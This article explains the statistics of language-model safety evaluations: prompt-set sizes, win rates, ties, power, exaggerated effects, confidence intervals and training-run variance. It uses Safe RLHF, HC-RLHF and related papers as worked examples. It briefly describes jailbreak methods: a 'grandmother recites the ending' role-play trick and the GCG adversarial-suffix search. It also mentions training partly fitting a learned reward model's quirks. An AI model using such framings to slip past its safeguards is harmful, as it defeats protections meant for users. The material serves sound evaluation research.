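# How reliable are reported safety improvements in language models? Sample size, tuning on the test set and multiple comparisons

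## How do papers measure a safety improvement?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. After this first stage of training, a model will often answer a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers add safety training, which is any further training meant to make the model less likely to produce harmful output. Researchers who propose a new method of safety training usually test it by putting the same questions to a model before and after the training. A person or another model grades the answers, and the researchers report the result as a percentage. The reliability of that percentage depends on details that readers tend to skip, such as the number of questions.

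### One experiment from start to finish

Several later papers reuse parts of an experiment from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 worked examples. About half of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful, which left plenty of room for an improvement to show.

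Dai and colleagues trained their models with a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training steers the chat model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and animal abuse. One learned model then scored helpfulness and another scored harm. Training raised the helpfulness score while holding average harm under a limit, with a penalty that grew when harm exceeded the limit and shrank when it did not. Three rounds of this produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

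They assembled their own prompt set, a fixed list of test inputs for scoring a model's safety or helpfulness, from three sources: prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word. The software can pick a word at random according to those probabilities, so a second try can give a different answer, or it can always take the most probable word. Papers in this field use both methods.

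A judge then decides whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is better. The judge can be a person but is more often a model. Dai and colleagues used both. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, received a question, two answers and a list of things to consider, and scored each answer out of ten. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs. The team converted these preferences into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Beaver-v3's harmlessness rating was 268 points above Alpaca-7B's when GPT-4 was the judge and 238 points above it when people were. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean Beaver-v3 would win about 82 and 80 percent of comparisons, respectively, counting a tie as half a win.

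Annotators also labeled individual answers as harmful or safe. The share labeled harmful fell from 53.08 percent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 percent for Beaver-v3, a far larger difference than later papers report between safety methods.

### What the percentage counts

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If two models explain how to get a wine stain out of a carpet and the judge prefers the new model's explanation, the new model gets one win. If it gets 60 wins, 15 ties and 25 losses over 100 prompts, its win rate is 60 percent.

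How ties are counted matters a good deal. Dropping them raises the same result to 71 percent, and counting them as successes raises it to 75 percent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) counts them as successes. On 300 randomly sampled prompts, its method matched or beat the unmodified baseline in 66.83 percent of comparisons on average. Two equally good models would also score about 67 percent on that measure if the judge declared a tie on a third of the prompts, so the score is hard to interpret without the number of ties.

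The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that a model fulfills. As a harmless example, a model might be told never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. It refuses when a user asks for the ending outright, so the user asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother recites the last chapter. If the model tells that story and reveals the ending, the attack has succeeded.

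*Safe Transformer* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 24.13 percent for a base model and 2.15 percent after safety training, averaged over three prompt sets and four ways of phrasing the request. The trained model fulfilled no harmful requests in most combinations, but on one prompt set it fulfilled 18.6 to 20.4 percent when extra text was appended to each request. A model with ordinary fine-tuning fulfilled 5.8 percent under the same conditions. Some papers also report a plain harmful response rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports both measures, using a GPT-4o-mini judge that matched human labels on 93 percent of 200 answers.

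A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so an attack success rate needs to be reported with a measure of over-refusal or helpfulness. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, the prompt set XSTest includes a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and a model that declines to answer, presumably because of the word "stab", has over-refused.

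### How long the lists are

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, examined this chain of steps from prompt to percentage. They put the usual length of a safety prompt set at 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Five common sets have these sizes:

| Prompt set | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 harmless, 200 harmful |
| StrongREJECT | 313 |
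| HarmBench | 400 |
| AdvBench | 520 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 |

Some test sets provide less evidence than their size suggests. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench and XSTest consist mainly of short English requests with a very repetitive structure. A model that refuses one such request will probably refuse its near-copies too.

Researchers often shorten the lists further, largely because many attacks need so much computation. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, including papers led by two of their own co-authors, Sophie Xhonneux (40 prompts) and Simon Geisler (100). At its default settings, GCG, a widely used attack that searches for a string of characters that stops a model from refusing, takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's computation) and 500 backward passes for every prompt. Testing for over-refusal takes much less computation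 because it needs only one answer per prompt, so even a poorly funded group could use a long list.

Beyer and colleagues accept that noisy results from a few prompts can serve as a proof of concept, but they object that many papers document their selection of prompts poorly or not at all. The next team then has to rerun every older method on its own selection to get a fair comparison, so the field saves no computing time.

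### The 83 prompts of Safe RLHF

The public code repository for Safe RLHF contains a short list of red-teaming prompts that other groups have used since. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) count 83 prompts and use all of them to measure the safety of models trained with SACPO, their method for training a model for helpfulness and then for safety, or in the reverse order. They report the win rate against Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as judge.

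Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on a separate set of 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval. The Safe RLHF study had used its red-teaming prompts to measure both safety and helpfulness, but Wachi and colleagues had noticed in early trials that some safety-trained models scored as more helpful on such prompts than human readers judged them to be.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) used the prompts from the repository to test their method, HC-RLHF, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They describe eight categories of prompts, including crime, privacy and social bias. Every percentage they report for these prompts corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 83 (6.02 percent, for example, is 5 of 83), which confirms that the list has 83 prompts.

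Neither 53.08 nor 2.45 percent corresponds to a whole number out of 83, so Dai and colleagues must have calculated their headline result from some other number of annotator labels.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed two methods, MoCAN and PECAN, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They too took their safety prompts from Dai and colleagues, and they gave Wachi and colleagues' instructions to their judge, a later version of GPT-4. Their safety win rates therefore very probably come from the same 83 prompts. They also reported MoCAN's average safety scores on a test set of roughly 3,000 entries, but those scores came from the same learned harm model that had guided MoCAN's training.

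The use of the 83 prompts is harder to trace in papers from 2026. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) trained a model with the Safe RLHF data and code and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers. Its method reached a harmlessness win rate of 82.1 percent, against 76.5 percent for Safe RLHF. No whole number of wins out of 83 gives either figure (68 wins would be 81.9 percent, and 69 would be 83.1), so the paper must have used other prompts or computed the rate differently, for instance by leaving out ties. *Safe Transformer* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* each use three other public sets.

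These papers use the same list, but the trained model, the judge and the judge's instructions changed between them, so a win rate of 70 percent in one paper and 75 percent in the next would not show that the later method is safer.

### Tossing coins

Ignoring ties, the new model either wins or loses on each prompt in a comparison, so each prompt is like a coin toss. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 62 heads, and wants to know whether the coin favors heads.

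Another 100 tosses of the same coin would give a slightly different number of heads. The standard error measures how much the share of heads typically varies between such sets of tosses. For a share *p* from *n* tosses, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 62 heads in 100 tosses, that is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

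A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If many people repeated the experiment and each calculated a 95 percent interval, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the coin's true rate. A common version takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 52.5 to 71.5 percent for this coin. Beyer and colleagues report an interval of 41.7 to 58.3 percent for a safety example in which attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary and the prompts it receives in use may differ from those in the test.

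The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, which here means that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 62 or more heads, or 38 or fewer, about 2 percent of the time, so *p* is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. The probability that the coin is fair also depends on how common biased coins are, so it differs from the p-value, though readers often confuse the two.

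Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, 100 tosses will give a significant result about 46 percent of the time. Raising the power to the customary 80 percent takes about 200 tosses. If the coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, reaching the same power takes nearly 800.

All of this assumes one coin. Suppose instead that someone tosses 20 fair coins 100 times each and keeps the one with the most heads. That coin will typically show about 59 heads, but if it is tossed another 100 times, it will average 50. Machine-learning researchers guard against this kind of luck by splitting their data into three sets. They use training data to change the model and validation data to choose among candidate models or settings. They hold out the test data from all of these choices and look at them only for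 the final result.

Chittepu and colleagues built a safety test on held-out data into their method. In one experiment, they trained on 72,000 samples and reserved 4,000 for the test. A learned harm model scores harm, and the method returns no model if the upper confidence limit on that harm is too high.

Three practices in safety papers call for these tools. Many papers report a win rate or an attack success rate from between 40 and 150 prompts. Some researchers also choose their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the weight given to safety) by the same metric that they then report. Wachi and colleagues, for instance, scored a wide range of settings with the win rates in their results. The third practice is running ablations, experiments that remove or vary one component of a method to see what it contributes. Dai and colleagues, for example, replaced their self-adjusting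 penalty on harm with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. In some published ablations, the safety score rises, falls and rises again as a setting increases, and the paper presents the best point as the method's result.

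## How large an improvement can a few dozen prompts detect?

The coin-tossing arithmetic also gives the smallest improvement that a comparison with a given number of prompts will reliably detect. If two equally good models are compared on *n* prompts, not counting ties, the new model's share of wins varies around 50 percent with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), or 0.5/√*n*. The result counts as significant if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent, so for an improvement the share must be above 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.

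Now suppose the new model would win a share *p* of all such prompts. Its observed share then scatters around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To get a significant result 80 percent of the time, the threshold has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors below *p*, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal and solving for *n* gives the sample-size formula:

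*n* = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

For a true win rate of 60 percent, the numerator is about 1.39 and the denominator is 0.10, so the comparison needs about 194 prompts. At 55 percent, the denominator halves and the comparison needs about 780 prompts. At 52 percent, it needs about 4,900. An exact calculation, which accounts for wins being whole numbers, usually adds a few prompts.

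The table applies the formula in reverse to prompt sets of the sizes that safety papers use and to two larger sets. The middle column comes from the exact calculation.

| Prompts, ties excluded | Fewest wins that count as significant | True win rate detected with 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 (68 percent) | 72 percent |
| 50 | 33 (66 percent) | 69 percent |
| 83 | 51 (61 percent) | 65 percent |
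| 100 | 61 (61 percent) | 64 percent |
| 150 | 88 (59 percent) | 61 percent |
| 300 | 168 (56 percent) | 58 percent |
| 1,000 | 532 (53 percent) | 54 percent |

A method that wins 60 percent of the time is a real improvement that a developer would want to know about. With 83 prompts and no ties, the comparison's power, or chance of detecting that improvement, is only about 44 percent.

Ties reduce the effective sample size, because a tie gives no information about which model is better. If the judge declares a tie on half of 100 prompts, the table's row for 50 prompts applies.

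### The HC-RLHF results

Chittepu and colleagues report losses, ties and wins separately, so readers can convert their percentages into counts. They compared three versions of each model: one with instruction tuning but no safety training, one trained with Safe RLHF, and one trained with their own method, HC-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the judge and randomized the order of the two answers in each pair. For the 83 prompts from the Safe RLHF repository, they instructed the judge to give each answer one overall score and to put harmlessness first.

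HC-RLHF starting from Llama 3.2-3B won 60 prompts, tied 17 and lost 6 against the model without safety training. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, it won 66, tied 12 and lost 5. Without ties, the Llama result is 60 wins to 6 losses. A fair coin would split 66 tosses at least that unevenly about three times in a trillion, so these prompts are enough to show that HC-RLHF has some effect.

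It is much less clear whether HC-RLHF does more than Safe RLHF, the method it is meant to improve on. For the Llama model, HC-RLHF had 23 wins, 46 ties and 14 losses. The sign test drops the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining 37 prompts at least that unevenly, which is about 19 percent of the time.

Chittepu and colleagues also drew 100 test prompts at random and had the judge compare the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. These are the counts for HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF in all six comparisons:

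| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Sign test *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 safety prompts, Llama | 23 | 46 | 14 | 0.19 |
| 83 safety prompts, Qwen | 29 | 37 | 17 | 0.10 |
| 100 prompts, helpfulness, Llama | 55 | 15 | 30 | 0.009 |
| 100 prompts, helpfulness, Qwen | 57 | 14 | 29 | 0.003 |
| 100 prompts, harmlessness, Llama | 46 | 25 | 29 | 0.06 |
| 100 prompts, harmlessness, Qwen | 49 | 18 | 33 | 0.10 |

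The helpfulness gains are clear. All four safety comparisons favor HC-RLHF, but none reaches significance. Adding up the two models' results on the 83 safety prompts gives 52 wins to 31 losses, with a *p* of about 0.03. That *p* is probably too low because it treats the results as independent, when both models answered the same prompts and a prompt that suits HC-RLHF in one model probably suits it in the other.

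These results do not show that the two methods are equally safe, either. For the Llama model, HC-RLHF won 62 percent of the prompts that had a winner, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 46 to 76 percent. HC-RLHF could therefore be slightly less safe than the other method or much safer. If the true rate is 62 percent, a comparison needs about 130 prompts with a winner to have 80 percent power. At this rate of ties, that requires about 290 prompts in total.

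Splitting the same data into categories reduces power further. Chittepu and colleagues also compared the methods within each of the eight prompt categories and found HC-RLHF tied or ahead in every one for the Llama model. But the 37 untied prompts average fewer than five per category, and even five wins out of five would give a *p* of 0.06.

The paper also reports scores from the learned harm and helpfulness models that had guided the training. The harm model classified fewer of HC-RLHF's answers as harmful than of Safe RLHF's. Where it rated both answers safe, the helpfulness model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70.21 percent of cases for Llama and 92.2 percent for Qwen. GPT-4o-mini, an outside judge, rated HC-RLHF's Qwen model more helpful on 57 of the 86 prompts that had a winner, or 66 percent. The two Qwen figures come from different prompts, so they are not strictly comparable, but a smaller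 gap under an outside judge is what one would expect if training had partly fitted the quirks of the learned helpfulness model.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

A test with low power can miss a real improvement, and it tends to exaggerate the improvements it does detect. Suppose a new method truly wins 55 percent of the time and a team tests it on 83 prompts with no ties. The power is about one in seven. A significant result in the method's favor requires at least 51 wins, or 61 percent, which is 11 points above 50 percent when the true edge is 5 points. Every such result therefore overstates the true edge by more than a factor of two. The average win rate among these results is about 64 percent, which exaggerates the edge 2.7 times.

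In 2000, Andrew Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx named two ways a significant result can mislead, and Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed how to calculate both for a particular study. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, which they measure by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. In the example with 83 prompts, about one significant result in 75 would show the better method doing worse.

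Both errors are worse when power is low. At 80 percent power, Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 and a negligible chance of a wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent.

One of their examples is a study of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for everyone else, a significant difference (*p* = 0.015). But research on births has rarely found any factor that shifts the sex ratio by more than a percentage point or two. The study's standard error was 3.3 points, so only an estimate of at least 6.5 points could have been significant. If the true difference was 1 point, a significant result from this design would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.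 If the true difference was 0.3 points, a significant result would exaggerate it 25-fold on average and have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time.

The calculation requires a realistic guess at the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist should come from outside the study. The effect observed in a small, promising study is likely to be too large, so a researcher who uses it to plan the next study will choose too few subjects. The estimate of 290 prompts for HC-RLHF is based on the observed 62 percent, so it is likely to be too low for the same reason. A cautious planner would assume a figure closer to 55 percent and use many more prompts.

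The psychologist Daniël Lakens and several co-authors argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that researchers have better tools than these measures. One is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would count as significant, which for win rates is the middle column of the table above. Another is an estimate corrected for the selection of significant results. They would also test whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about, instead of focusing on wrong signs. Gelman replied beneath a blog post by Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, that he still recommends the measures and thinks nearly every study should start with a calculation of this kind. The two sides disagree about which number to report, but both accept that selecting significant results from small studies inflates the effects. With 83 prompts, both approaches show that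 no significant win rate can be below 61 percent, whatever the true rate is.

### Two fields that measured their own power

Neuroscientists debated small samples a decade before safety researchers did. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues took 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question, and treated each pooled effect as the true one. They then estimated the power of the individual studies, meaning their chance of detecting that effect. The median was 21 percent. If that was representative, most neuroscience studies would have missed the effects they were looking for, and the significant findings would have greatly overestimated the size of those effects.

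Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed each of the 730 studies in those meta-analyses in *Power-up*. They found a similar median power, 23 percent, but argued that a single median describes the field badly because the studies fall into distinct groups. Median power was 11 percent in studies that looked for links between particular genes and a trait or illness, and 50 percent in psychology. Almost every subfield had some studies with excellent power. Many of the studies with the lowest power came from meta-analyses that had found no effect at all, where power is bound to be low.

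Power also depends heavily on the size of the effect that researchers are looking for. In *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, which covers thousands of papers, the median psychology result had a power of 0.16 for a small effect, 0.60 for a medium one and 0.81 for a large one. Likewise, in the HC-RLHF results, the same 83 prompts gave ample power for the comparison with the untrained model but very little for the comparison with Safe RLHF.

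The closest precedent is *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a paper from language processing research. It considers a comparison of two chatbots in which 65 percent of the population prefers the second. A sample of 100 people gives a statistically significant result more than 80 percent of the time, but a sample of 25 does so only about 30 percent of the time.

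They then estimated how large an improvement each test in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, could detect with 80 percent power, and compared that with the improvements that papers had claimed. The test set MRPC has 1,725 items and could detect a gain of about 1.6 percentage points, but the average claimed gain was 0.6. They predicted that only 46 percent of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power. These test sets are many times larger than a typical safety set, but they were still too small because the best models' scores had become so close.

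Card and colleagues surveyed the human evaluations in 41 papers from a leading 2019 conference. In 69 percent of the experiments, raters saw 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, had adequate power only if the models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. This assumes that ratings varied as much as they did in most of the datasets Card and colleagues examined.

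Most of the GLUE papers reported no significance test, which changes the exaggeration calculation. If researchers publish any result above 50 percent, instead of only significant ones, the average published edge for a true win rate of 55 percent on 83 prompts would be about 1.35 times the true edge, instead of 2.7 times. But many more of the published improvements would be noise.

Card and colleagues recommend calculating power before an experiment, and their simulation method works even when no formula exists. The researcher assumes a true effect, simulates thousands of datasets of the planned size, and runs the planned significance test on each. Power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the assumed direction. The simulations in their paper took minutes on a laptop. They warn against calculating power afterward from the observed effect, because this only restates the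 *p*-value.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

A win rate compares two models on each prompt, since the judge sees both answers together. An attack success rate usually comes from scoring each model separately, and researchers who then compare only the two totals ignore how the models differed on each prompt.

The same totals can be strong or weak evidence of an improvement, depending on which prompts each model failed. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 prompts and a new one to 10. From the totals alone, the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 5, which is barely significant. If the new model's 10 failures are all among the old model's 20, the new model fixed ten failures and introduced none. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way about twice in a thousand tries, so *p* is about 0.002. If only two failures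 overlap, the new model fixed 18 and introduced eight, and *p* is about 0.08.

The sign test counts only the prompts on which the two models differ. For yes-or-no outcomes it is called McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard way to compare two models on the same items. In their example, there are 500 items and the true difference is 2 percentage points. If the models agree on 90 percent of the items, the power is about 25 percent. If they agree on 97.5 percent, the same 500 items are enough for 80 percent power, because fewer random disagreements obscure the difference.

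*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) covers the general case. When two models tend to miss the same questions, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels the variation they share. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, the variance of the difference is 1 − *r* times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves both the variance and the number of questions needed. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra answers from either model.

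Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and concludes that new test sets should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly reduces the variance by a third, when Miller's own formula reduces it by half. The corrected figure is about 730, which is still far more questions than the usual safety set has. Miller also suggests drawing several answers to each question and averaging their scores, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from the choice of questions.

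A test gives less precise results when many of its questions are similar. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss every question about it. Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for this grouping. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP was only about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. Safety test sets with many near-identical prompts, such as AdvBench, presumably lose precision in the same way, though the loss depends on how similarly a model responds to those prompts.

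### Intervals for small sets, and what zero failures means

Miller recommends the ordinary confidence interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that researchers often have too few prompts for this approximation to be accurate.

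They tested the interval on simulated evaluations, where they knew each model's true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Then they counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers make by repeatedly resampling their data, also contained it less often than their nominal level.

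Despite the shortfall of 2.5 points, the ordinary interval is fine for most purposes when results are near 50 percent. It is least reliable near 0 and 100 percent, where safety-trained models tend to score. If a model gives two harmful answers to 50 prompts, the interval runs from −1.4 to 9.4 percent, although a negative rate is impossible. If it gives none, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if 50 prompts had proved the model perfectly safe. A model that answers 2 percent of harmful requests still has a 36 percent chance of answering none in a sample of 50.

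Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are compatible with the data. It uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply instead of the one estimated from the sample. For two harmful answers in 50, it runs from 1.1 to 13.5 percent, and standard statistical software calculates it in one line. The second is a Bayesian interval, for which the researcher starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and updates on the results. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, is also safe but tends to be wider than necessary.

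The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which a *p*-value does not. Applied to the untied prompts among the 83, it puts the probability that HC-RLHF is better than Safe RLHF at about 93 percent for the Llama model and 96 percent for Qwen. Those figures look more encouraging than the *p*-values of 0.19 and 0.10, although both come from the same counts. They depend on the starting assumption that a win rate of 90 percent is as likely as one of 52 percent. Someone who expects most new methods to be only slightly better or worse than the old ones would initially give more weight to rates near 50 percent and end up less confident that HC-RLHF is better.

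Bowyer and colleagues accept that the ordinary interval works when its assumptions hold. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use, do no worse on large sets, and spare the researcher from deciding what counts as large enough.

If a model's true failure rate is *q*, the chance that it gets through 50 independent prompts without a failure is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is 5.8 percent. A perfect score on 50 prompts is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a model that gives a harmful answer to about one request in 17. The highest failure rate compatible with a perfect score is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 6 percent for 50 prompts, 3 percent for 100, and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

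Chittepu and colleagues report a similar result for HC-RLHF, which is supposed to limit the chance of returning an unsafe model, as scored by the learned harm model, to 10 percent. They ran it 30 times on a smaller Qwen model and got no unsafe models, which they report as a failure rate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0. Thirty runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 9.5 percent, so the experiment barely supports the 10 percent limit and could not have supported a stricter one.

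Low failure rates also limit what a comparison can show. If a new method fixes six failures and adds none, *p* is 0.03, but if it fixes only five, *p* is 0.06. So when the older method fails on only five prompts in a set, no new method can be significantly better on that set, even with a perfect score. As safety training improves, a prompt set that was once large enough becomes too small to separate the best methods, as happened with the smaller GLUE tests.

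### When a few dozen prompts are enough

Defenders of small test sets can point out that a few dozen prompts are enough when the effect is large. HC-RLHF beat the untrained Llama model on 60 of 66 untied prompts. If 91 percent is the true rate, nine untied prompts are enough for 80 percent power, and a list of about a dozen prompts would normally include that many. Dai and colleagues reported that harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent with Beaver-v3, and 20 prompts would detect a difference that large more than 90 percent of the time. A researcher can therefore use a few dozen prompts to learn whether a new idea works at all, and insisting on 1,000 for that purpose would waste money.

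This defense is correct for comparisons with an untrained model, but a paper on a new method usually also claims that it beats the previous best method. The improvement over the previous method tends to be small, as on GLUE, because earlier methods have already made the easy gains. A very large improvement over an untrained model is not evidence of a small improvement over a rival method, even when both appear in the same table.

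Statistical significance is arguably the wrong standard for a practical decision. A developer who must choose now between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, at equal cost and with nothing else to go on, should pick the one with 23 wins over the one with 14. Waiting for a *p* below 0.05 would only delay the choice. The evidence is still weak, however, and how much safer the new method is remains uncertain, because the interval for its win rate runs from 46 to 76 percent.

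A small sample is easier to justify when each prompt takes a lot of computation to test. An attack such as GCG does, and 50 prompts under a strong attack may be more informative than 1,000 plain requests that any trained model refuses. A win rate takes only one answer from each model and one call to a judge per prompt. Chittepu and colleagues had already trained several models on tens of thousands of prompts, had a large held-out dataset, and used a cheap judge, so testing several hundred prompts would have added little to the cost.

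A small set of well-chosen questions can estimate a model's score as accurately as a larger random set. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) tests this on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. With 100 selected questions, less than 1 percent of the total, its best method estimated a model's score on the whole collection with an average error below 2 percentage points. For a model that gets 65 percent right, 100 random questions would give an average error of nearly 4 points, so matching the selected set would take at least three times as many random questions. Using fewer questions also saves money, since testing one model on HELM, another large collection, can cost over $10,000.

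One simple way to choose such a subset is to find questions that predict how models do on others. If models that get question A right also tend to get B, C and D right, A can represent all four. *tinyBenchmarks* notes that this can fail when the pattern is a coincidence or when the new model is unusual, such as one that specializes in one field. Safety training deliberately changes which requests a model refuses, so patterns from older models may not hold for a newly trained one.

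Even a perfectly chosen subset can only reproduce the score on the full benchmark. MMLU has more than 10,000 questions, so its full score is precise enough to be worth reproducing. HarmBench has only 400 prompts. If a model fails on half of them, its full score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and no selection of 50 prompts can give a more precise estimate.

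## How much do results vary with the training run, the sampled answers and the judge?

A confidence interval like those for HC-RLHF is calculated as if the trained models were fixed and the judge's verdicts were correct. It accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were on the list and which answers the models gave. A paper that recommends a method of safety training also claims that other teams who use the method will get safer models, and that the new answers are actually less harmful, not just rated so by one judge. Even a very large prompt set cannot establish either claim.

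### Four sources of variance

Suppose a team trains a model, gives it a harmful request, samples one answer and asks a judge whether the answer is harmful. The verdict could change with a different prompt, another answer to the same prompt or a different judge. It could also change with another training run, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

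The law of total variance splits the variance of a result *Y* by any source of variation *S*:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *S*)]

Here E means an average. If *S* is the training run, the first term measures how much the runs' average harm rates differ from one another, and the second measures how much the verdicts vary within a typical run. Applying the law again to the second term splits it further, by prompt, answer and judge. For a score that averages over *m* training runs, *n* prompts, *k* answers per prompt from each run, and *j* judges, this gives approximately:

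Var(score) = V(run)/*m* + V(prompt)/*n* + V(answer)/(*m* × *n* × *k*) + V(judge)/*j*

V(judge) is the variance in strictness between judges. A judge's random errors on individual answers count toward V(answer). The formula is approximate because it leaves out interactions, such as when two judges are equally strict overall but object to different answers.

With one training run (*m* = 1) and one judge (*j* = 1), V(run) and V(judge) stay at full size however many prompts the team uses.

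### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Suppose two training methods each produce models that give harmful answers to 20 percent of requests on average. The true rate varies randomly between training runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A team trains one model with each method, tests each model on a separate random sample of prompts, and runs an ordinary significance test on the difference. The judge makes no errors.

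| Prompts per model | Standard error from the usual formula | True standard error | How often equally good methods differ "significantly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 7.1 points | 12 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 4.6 points | 45 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 4.3 points | 80 percent |

The false alarm rate should be 5 percent in every row, but it rises with the number of prompts. This happens because the usual standard error shrinks toward zero, while the true standard error cannot fall below 4.2 points, the part that comes from the training runs. Training five models with each method and testing each model on 200 new prompts takes the same 1,000 answers per method as the middle row, but reduces the true standard error from 4.6 to 2.6 points.

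Biologists and medical researchers call this error pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from separate subjects. Suppose a biologist gives a drug to one mouse and a placebo to another, then measures 1,000 cells from each. The 2,000 measurements show precisely how the two mice differ, but they cannot show what the drug does, because two untreated mice would also differ. In a comparison of training methods, each training run corresponds to a mouse and each prompt to a cell.

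Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the algebraic reason. Noise averages out over questions only if it is independent from one question to the next. Randomness in sampling answers is independent in this way, but randomness in training is not, because one training run affects all of a model's answers. Rewordings of the same question are not independent either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, put 30 questions to each model in six wordings each, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions so that six wordings of one question would not count as six independent pieces of evidence.

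The remedy is to treat each training run as one observation and compare the two groups of runs with a *t*-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating spread from only a few runs. In the example, with 1,000 prompts per run, a difference would typically have to reach 14 points to be significant with two runs per method, about 7 points with three runs and about 5 points with five.

Extra training runs matter when the claim is about a method that other people will use. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release is safer than its last one has only two models to compare, so it needs a long list of prompts rather than extra runs.

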